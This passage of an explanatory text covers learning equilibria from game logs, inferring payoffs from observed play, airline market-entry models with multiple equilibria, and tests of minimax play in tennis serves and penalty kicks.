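where A is the larger player's number of actions. To define C, suppose one player follows the expert while the other plays a best response to the learner's copy. Take the largest ratio, over all states, between how often this play visits a state and how often the log does. C is the sum of the two ratios, one for each choice of the deviating player. With 20 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and C = 2, a gap of 1 takes about 23 billion recorded games by this formula, when total payoffs can be as high as 10.

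The proof separates the two players' errors. Let V(x, y) be the row player's total payoff, (x\*, y\*) the experts' equilibrium and (x̂, ŷ) the copies. Let x′ be a best response to ŷ, and y′ a best response to x̂. Since V(x′, y\*) ≤ V(x\*, y\*) ≤ V(x\*, y′), the duality gap V(x′, ŷ) − V(x̂, y′) is at most

[V(x′, ŷ) − V(x′, y\*)] + [V(x\*, y′) − V(x̂, y′)].

The first bracket depends only on how well the learner has copied the column player, and the second depends only on how well it has copied the row player.

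In a general-sum game, we have to bound each player's gain separately. For player i, with x′ᵢ a best response to the others' copies, the gain is at most

[uᵢ(x′ᵢ, others' copies) − uᵢ(x′ᵢ, other experts)] + [uᵢ(experts) − uᵢ(all copies)].

The second bracket is the value gap. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' value gaps are equal and opposite, so they cancel when we add the gains. In a general-sum game they remain, but we can bound them using only data on the equilibrium path, which the log contains. Bounding the first bracket requires data on one-sided deviations in either kind of game. This bracket also sums the errors in copying all the other players, so it grows with their number, but not exponentially. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) extends its method to general-sum games with n players, also without exponential growth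 in n.

Zero-sum structure thus simplifies the errors but does not make up for missing data. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues prove that when no coefficient of this kind is finite, a learner can be left with a gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited records and full knowledge of how actions lead from state to state. In their game, each pair of actions leads to a different state, so knowing the transitions does not help the learner return to states covered by the records.

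### Deviations that only a bad copy invites

In the three-state game, the column player is indifferent between Stay and Leave. Suppose instead that Stay pays the row player −0.1 in every remaining round. Leaving is then a mistake against the expert, because the column player gives up 0.1 per round. Every best response to an expert stays within states that the log covers. Even so, as the log grows, the copies approach the experts only in those states. The learner still has to guess p, and for some p a column player who leaves can gain at least 0.4 per round, or 3.6 over ten rounds.

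Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues conclude that the right measure is C_max. We again take the largest ratio between visits under a deviation and visits in the log, but now the deviating player may play a best response to any policy at all, not just to the expert's. C_max is infinite in the three-state game. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies on a log needs on the order of

C_max/ε²

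records for a gap of ε.

Their proof also uses a game with three states, in which the state after Leave is matching pennies with one payoff raised from 1 to 1 + Δ, for one of two small values of Δ. With these payoffs, the column player cannot gain by leaving, because a row player who tosses a fair coin after Leave gets at least 0 against either column, and staying also gives 0. Using the table with p instead fixes this problem, and the rest of the argument then holds. Let p be either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and suppose the row player loses much less than ε when the column player stays. Telling the two games apart takes about 1/ε² observations of the expert row player after Leave. If only one record in C_max includes that state, the learner needs about C_max/ε² records.

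For example, if column players leave by mistake in 1% of games, C_max is 100 and a gap of 0.05 takes on the order of 40,000 records. The upper bound for copying grows like C_max²/ε². Therefore, no method can improve on copying's dependence on ε, though a better one might need up to C_max times fewer records.

### Asking the experts

If the experts will answer questions, the learner can ask them for the missing records. The table compares the bounds for zero-sum games, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In discounted games, H stands for 1/(1 − γ).

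| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A log | H⁴SA C_max²/ε² |
| MAIL-BRO | Experts and a best-response oracle | H⁴SA²/ε⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Experts | H¹²S⁴A⁵/ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Experts | H⁷S³A³/ε² |

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues introduced MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL. The first relies on an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. MURMAIL replaces the oracle with an opponent that it trains to seek out the states where the copy and the expert differ most, and this costs many more queries. MAIL-WARM, from Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, separates exploring from copying:

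1. Keep the expert column player fixed, so that the row player faces an ordinary one-player problem.
2. For each state and step, train row policies whose only reward is for reaching that state at that step.
3. Play these policies against the expert and record what the expert does.
4. Copy the expert column player from these records, then repeat with the roles swapped.

This works because the error splits into two parts, each involving one expert and one deviating player, so the learner never needs to explore both players' deviations at once or know any payoffs. The records may lack states that are very hard to reach, but those states contribute little to the error.

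At ε = 0.1, going from ε⁻⁸ to ε⁻² reduces that factor from 100 million to 100. The other factors are still large, so with 20 states, ten actions and ten steps, the MAIL-WARM bound is about 8 × 10¹⁵ queries, compared with 10³⁰ for MURMAIL. In practice both methods need far fewer queries. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues tested them on a 72-state race between two players on a 3 by 3 grid. The gap leveled off when copying a log but kept shrinking for both query methods, and MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer queries than MURMAIL.

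### Records from more than one equilibrium

A log may combine the play of experts who follow different equilibria. In a zero-sum game, a learner that imitates the log still plays optimally if every expert plays optimally in every state. The learner's action frequencies in each state are then an average of the experts' optimal strategies, which is also optimal because the set of optimal strategies is convex.

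Pooling can even help by covering more states. In the three-state game, when Stay has a payoff of 0, always leaving is also part of an equilibrium. If half the records come from each equilibrium, half show the expert row player using the table, so the learner can estimate p. When Stay has a payoff of −0.1, no equilibrium involves leaving, so pooling covers no additional states. In the grid race, copying had a smaller gap when the log mixed several equilibria, but the gap still did not shrink to zero. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues consider such logs unrealistic in most settings, so they turned to asking experts.

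In a general-sum game, pooling records from different pairs can produce copied strategies that are not in equilibrium. If half of the recorded pairs in a stag hunt always hunt stag and the rest always hunt hare, the learner gets the same average strategies as it did from the hunters who took turns, and more records do not help. The bound on each player's gain fails here because it requires a single equilibrium to have produced the whole log. If the log identifies the pairs, the learner can avoid the problem by copying only one of them. In a zero-sum game, it can pool the records without knowing who produced them.

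## Inferring payoffs from observed behaviour

Copying recorded players works only while the game stays the same. An auction house that wants to predict bids under new rules has no record of such bids, so it needs to know what the bidders want. Inverse game theory is the task of inferring payoffs from behaviour.

Suppose we know the strategies (x, y) exactly. The feasible payoff set contains every pair of matrices (A, B), with entries between −1 and 1, that satisfies

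(Ay)ᵢ ≤ xᵀAy for every row i, and (xᵀB)ⱼ ≤ xᵀBy for every column j.

These are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, with the payoffs now as the unknowns. A game whose payoffs are all zero always satisfies them, since every condition becomes 0 ≤ 0. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) extends this to every game with constant payoffs, where any pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

The set is usually large even without such trivial games. Suppose both players in a two-action game toss fair coins. The row player's conditions then reduce to A₁₁ + A₁₂ = A₂₁ + A₂₂, and the column player's to a similar equation, which leaves six of the eight payoffs free. Matching pennies fits, and so does the game in which two players each get 1 for choosing the same door. If we also know that the game is zero-sum, one matrix has to satisfy both equations, so it must have the form

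| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | a | b |
| **Tails** | b | a |

Only two payoffs are now free, but the coin tosses reveal neither the stakes nor which player wants the coins to match.

### An action that players almost never choose

The analyst sees only a sample of actions and has to estimate the set of games from it. Barbara and colleagues count an estimate as accurate to within ε if every game in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose payoffs all differ from its own by at most ε, and vice versa. They use an example in which the column player always chooses Left to show that such accuracy can be impossible for exact equilibria.

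Suppose the column player always chooses Left. If the row player always chooses Bottom, the only condition on the row player's payoffs is that Bottom earns at least as much as Top against Left. If the row player instead chooses Top once in a million rounds, Top and Bottom must earn exactly the same, because a player mixes only between equally good actions. A game in which Bottom earns 1 and Top earns −1 fits the first behaviour. The closest game that fits the second has both payoffs at 0, a distance of 1 from the first game.

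To tell these players apart, the analyst has to see Top at least once. If the row player chooses Top with probability π, seeing it with probability 1 − δ takes about

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π))

rounds. For 95% confidence this is 299 rounds when π = 0.01 and about 30,000 when π = 0.0001. It grows without limit as π approaches zero, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every equilibrium.

The problem disappears if every action in use has at least some known probability π_min. With n actions per player, Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

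log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term comes from finding out which actions the players use, and the second from estimating their frequencies. A simple method reaches this rate. It computes the observed frequencies x̂ and ŷ and returns every game for which (x̂, ŷ) is an equilibrium. This works because if the true strategies are an equilibrium of a matrix A, the actions the row player uses earn equal payoffs against the column player's true strategy, and against ŷ their payoffs differ by at most twice the total error in ŷ. Raising the payoffs in the weaker rows to make up the difference, and rescaling slightly to stay between −1 and 1, gives a nearby matrix for which (x̂, ŷ) is an equilibrium.

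Allowing approximate play also removes the jump. Suppose we know only that the players are in an α-equilibrium. In the example, if a player always chooses Bottom, Top's payoff could exceed Bottom's by up to α. With α = 0.2, this limit rises only to 0.21 if the player chooses Top 5% of the time, so the two feasible sets are almost the same. In general, actions played with probability much smaller than α have little effect on the feasible set.

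It does not absorb actions whose probability is close to α/2. With α = 0.1, a player who chooses Top 5% of the time may be giving up as much as 2 each time, since 5% of 2 is 0.1. At 6.5%, the most it can cost is 1.54. To estimate the payoffs to within 0.1, the analyst has to distinguish these two players, which takes more than a thousand rounds. In general the requirement is of order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

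when ε is small, so it grows as play gets closer to an exact equilibrium. This gives analysts something to do with a log of exact play in which some actions are very rare: they can choose α themselves and estimate the larger set of games for which the play is an α-equilibrium. The true payoffs are still in it.

All these rates are the same for zero-sum and general-sum games. The zero-sum proofs take more work because one matrix must satisfy both players' conditions. The jump comes from the requirement that actions in use earn equal payoffs, which applies to both kinds of game. The log comes from one pair of strategies, and the analyst asks which games have that pair among their equilibria, so it doesn't matter whether those games have other equilibria.

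Quantal response equilibrium avoids the jump in another way, because its players use every action with positive probability. Taking logarithms in its logit version gives

log(xᵢ/xₖ) = λ[(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₖ].

In a logit model with λ = 1, a player who chooses one action 60% of the time and the other 40% must expect 0.41 more from the first, so the payoffs cannot all be zero. This added information comes from assuming a particular form for people's mistakes. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses a model of this kind to infer the payoffs of zero-sum games. The equations may still not determine every payoff, so the paper estimates the set of feasible payoffs, and its estimate converges to the whole set as the number of samples grows.

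### Two firms and one market

Economists are more likely to see many markets once each than to see one pair of players repeat the same equilibrium thousands of times. Payoffs differ across these markets and the equilibria may too, so multiplicity of equilibria becomes a problem. The standard example is two firms deciding whether to enter a market.

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | s₁ − d₁, s₂ − d₂ | s₁, 0 |
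| **Stay out** | 0, s₂ | 0, 0 |

Firm 1 earns s₁ if it enters alone and s₁ − d₁ if firm 2 enters too. Firm 2's payoffs are defined the same way, with s₂ and d₂. The firms know s₁ and s₂, while the analyst knows only how they vary across markets. If s₁ lies between 0 and d₁, and s₂ between 0 and d₂, each firm profits only if it enters alone. The market then has two pure-strategy equilibria, one with each firm as the only entrant.

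Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, and d₁ = d₂ = 2. For each outcome, the table gives the probability that it is the only equilibrium and the probability that it is one of two.

| Outcome | Only equilibrium | One of two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither enters | 1/16 | 0 |
| Both enter | 1/16 | 0 |
| Only firm 1 enters | 5/16 | 4/16 |
| Only firm 2 enters | 5/16 | 4/16 |

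Counting every equilibrium in full makes the probabilities add up to 20/16, so the usual method of choosing the payoffs that make the data most likely does not apply. We know that firm 1 is alone in the 5/16 of markets where nothing else is an equilibrium. In the other 4/16 it is alone some unknown fraction of the time, and a fraction lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

5/16 ≤ P(only firm 1 enters) ≤ 9/16.

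Elie Tamer used inequalities of this kind in 2003 to study two-firm games. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, extended them to any number of firms. They leave out mixed equilibria to simplify computation, as the table does.

Now reverse the problem. The analyst knows the distribution of s₁ and s₂ but not d₁ or d₂, and finds that neither firm enters in 1/16 of markets, both enter in 1/16, firm 1 is alone in 8/16 and firm 2 in 6/16. Both firms enter when s₁ > d₁ and s₂ > d₂, so

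(3 − d₁)(3 − d₂) = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The bounds on the other outcomes restrict d₁ to between 1 and 2.25, and d₂ falls from 2.5 to 1.67 as d₁ rises over that range. Economists call such payoffs partially identified, because even data from infinitely many markets would not narrow the range further.

Each point in the range corresponds to a different assumption about which equilibrium occurs when there is more than one. If firm 2 always enters when either firm could, then d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2.5. If firm 1 always enters instead, then d₁ = 2.25 and d₂ = 1.67. If a coin toss decides, then d₁ = 1.61 and d₂ = 2.28. An analyst who fixes a selection rule in advance gets a single answer, but part of that answer comes from the rule.

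In 1990, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss proposed avoiding the problem by analysing only the number of firms that enter. Whenever this game has two pure equilibria, both have exactly one entrant. The model therefore predicts one entrant in exactly 14/16 of markets, and ordinary statistical methods apply. If the firms affect each other equally, the data give d₁ = d₂ = 2.

The number of entrants omits which firms entered. Without the assumption that d₁ = d₂, d₁ could be anything from 0 to 2.67 based on that number alone. In other games, the equilibria can also differ in their number of entrants. If each firm's profit rises when the other enters, as in the stag hunt, both firms enter in one equilibrium and neither enters in the other. With one large and two small firms, only the large firm may enter in one equilibrium and only the two small firms in another.

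A better source of information is a variable that affects only one firm's profit, such as its distance from its nearest hub. In markets where firm 2's costs are so high that it never enters, firm 1 faces no competitor, so its choices reveal its payoffs. Ciliberto and Tamer prove that if such variables range widely enough for both firms, they determine all the payoffs in the two-firm model. In practice the variables have a limited range, so they usually only narrow the set of possible payoffs.

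### Six airlines in 2,742 markets

Ciliberto and Tamer applied the bounds to American air travel in the second quarter of 2001. Their data covered 2,742 markets, each a trip between two airports. The possible entrants were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines, and a group of small low-cost ones, so a market could have any of 64 combinations. About 7% of markets had no airline and 1% had all six.

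For each market and each guess at the payoffs, a computer drew the unobserved part of the airlines' profits many times and listed the equilibria for each draw. The lower bound on an outcome's probability was the share of draws in which it was the only equilibrium, and the upper bound was the share in which it was an equilibrium, unique or not. The estimated payoffs were those whose bounds came closest to containing the observed frequencies.

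Ciliberto and Tamer first assumed that every airline hurts its competitors equally. In simulations of that model, 83.7% of markets had several equilibria that differed in which airlines entered, but never in how many. When they let this harm vary by airline, the number of entrants also differed between equilibria in 52.3% of markets. Bresnahan and Reiss's method would not work in those markets.

The equal-effects assumption also distorted other estimates. Under it, the estimated effect of a market's distance on profit was 4.4 to 7.0, compared with 0.1 to 1.0 in the more flexible model. In the flexible model, American's presence lowered competitors' profits by 8.8 to 10.9 in the model's units, and the presence of a small low-cost airline lowered them by 14.6 to 19.6. These ranges are 95% confidence regions, so they reflect both sampling error and uncertainty about which equilibrium the airlines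 play.

Under both models, the observed outcome was among the predicted equilibria in only about a third of the markets. The flexible model also treats each market as a separate game, because it takes an airline's network as given when the airline decides whether to enter a market. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer later estimated entry and prices together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*, and found that ignoring entry decisions biases estimates of how strongly demand responds to prices.

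### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

In a zero-sum game, a player's win rate should be the same for each action they use, whichever equilibrium each player has in mind. This is because optimal strategies are interchangeable and every equilibrium has the same value v, so each action that an optimal strategy uses earns exactly v against every optimal strategy of the opponent. We can test this prediction without knowing the payoffs. If players repeat the game, their choices should also be random, with no pattern from one round to the next.

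Walker and Wooders tested both predictions on first serves in professional tennis in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). The server aims left or right and the receiver guesses a side. One of them wins the point, so their chances of winning add up to 1, and subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. Walker and Wooders treated each combination of server and side of the court served from as a separate game, giving 40 games from ten matches. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right.

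Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football, mostly from the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side without waiting to see the kick. Palacios-Huerta could observe both players' choices and therefore estimate the whole payoff table, which gives the percentage of kicks that score. "Natural" is the side a kicker finds easier, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right.

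| | Goalkeeper: other side | Goalkeeper: natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker: other side** | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| **Kicker: natural side** | 92.9 | 69.9 |

This table's equilibrium value is a scoring rate of 79.6%, and the actual rate was 80.1%. Kickers should choose the other side 38.5% of the time and did so in 40.0% of kicks. Goalkeepers should choose it 42.0% of the time and did so in 42.3%. A goalkeeper who knew the kickers' actual frequencies could have reduced the scoring rate by only half a percentage point.

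Both studies also tested the predictions separately for each game or player. Palacios-Huerta's tests cover the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 kicks each.

| | Tennis serves | Penalty kicks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of equal win rates | 40 | 42 |
| Rejections at the 5% level | 1 | 3 |
| Rejections expected by chance | 2 | 2.1 |
| Rejections of random order | 5 | 2 |

Tennis players switched sides too often to be choosing at random, as people usually do in laboratory experiments. Footballers did not.

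Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose studied penalty kicks in 2002 with a smaller data set. Most players took part in five or fewer kicks, so they could not test players one by one, and pooling players can give misleading results. Suppose one kicker scores 90% of the time on either side and kicks right 80% of the time, while another scores 70% on either side and kicks right 40% of the time. Each kicker fits the theory, but their pooled kicks score 83% on the right and 75% on the left. Chiappori and colleagues therefore worked out which predictions still hold when players are pooled, and according to Palacios-Huerta, both their data and his support those predictions.

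### What the tests could have missed

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. Walker and Wooders checked this by simulation, using a made-up payoff table in which the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time. If receivers instead guessed left half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61.0% on the right. A joint test of all 40 games would detect this difference with probability 0.58, and a test of a single game, with about 76 serves, would detect it with probability of only about 0.1. If receivers guessed left 40% of the time, the joint test's probability of detecting the difference would rise to 0.98, so the tennis data rule out large departures from equilibrium but not moderate ones.

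Palacios-Huerta's tests are somewhat stronger. If opponents chose each side half the time, the tests would detect it with probability 0.70 in the kickers' results and 0.92 in the goalkeepers'. He also objects that Walker and Wooders could test only servers, since nobody recorded the receivers' guesses, and that they selected long matches, which may have been long because both players mixed well.

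If the direction of the serve made no difference to the point, as in the game of zeros, the tennis data would also show equal win rates on both sides, however badly the players mixed. Walker and Wooders rule this out by assumption. The assumption is unnecessary for the penalty data, because the scoring rate depends strongly on whether the goalkeeper guesses correctly.

Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, argue that field studies have often supported the theory because their samples were too small to reject it. Using much larger data sets on baseball and American football, they reject it. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon* reports that a broader set of tennis matches passes all of Walker and Wooders's tests, but that serves may depend on earlier serves and how well they worked. Evidence for the theory comes from nearly half a million serves in about 3,000 matches,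 where men's win rates are very close to equal and women's somewhat less so. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, had the same pairs of junior footballers face each other repeatedly, and the results also fit the theory.

The evidence for equal win rates in tennis and penalty kicks is stronger than the evidence that professionals in general play minimax strategies. But a test of win rates can at least reject the zero-sum model. In the two-firm example, the entry model is consistent with any share of markets between 5/16 and 9/16 where only firm 1 enters.

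### Playing the inferred game

Solving an inferred game can yield an equilibrium that performs arbitrarily badly in the real game, according to a warning by Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) that Barbara and colleagues cite. The observed strategies are always an equilibrium of the inferred game, but a solver may return a different one. For example, if two players toss fair coins in matching pennies, an analyst may infer a game in which every payoff is zero. Every pair of strategies is an equilibrium of that game, so a solver may return "always Heads", which loses every round of the real game to an opponent who notices.

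Inferring a game with only one equilibrium would prevent this, but the solver would then have to return the frequencies in the log, which the analyst could have copied without inferring anything. The inferred payoffs are useful mainly when the game changes, and then the payoffs that the log did not determine begin to matter.

Suppose two players play matching pennies for stakes of 1, and an analyst who sees only their choices infers stakes of 0.1. No amount of this data can expose the error, because both players choose Heads half the time in equilibrium at either stake. Now suppose the row player gets a bonus of 0.5 when both coins show Heads. The row player should choose Heads with probability 0.44, which guarantees an average of 0.11 per round. The analyst would instead recommend a probability of 0.22, and an opponent who always shows Heads would then win 0.44 per round on average.

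The data can determine some predictions much more precisely than the payoffs behind them. Suppose a subsidy raises s₁ and s₂ by 1 in every market of the two-firm example. Across the payoffs that fit the data, d₁ ranges from 1 to 2.25, but the predicted share of markets that both firms enter rises from 6% to between 25% and 28%. The predicted share that only firm 1 enters ranges from 18% to 62%, because it also depends on which equilibrium the firms choose.
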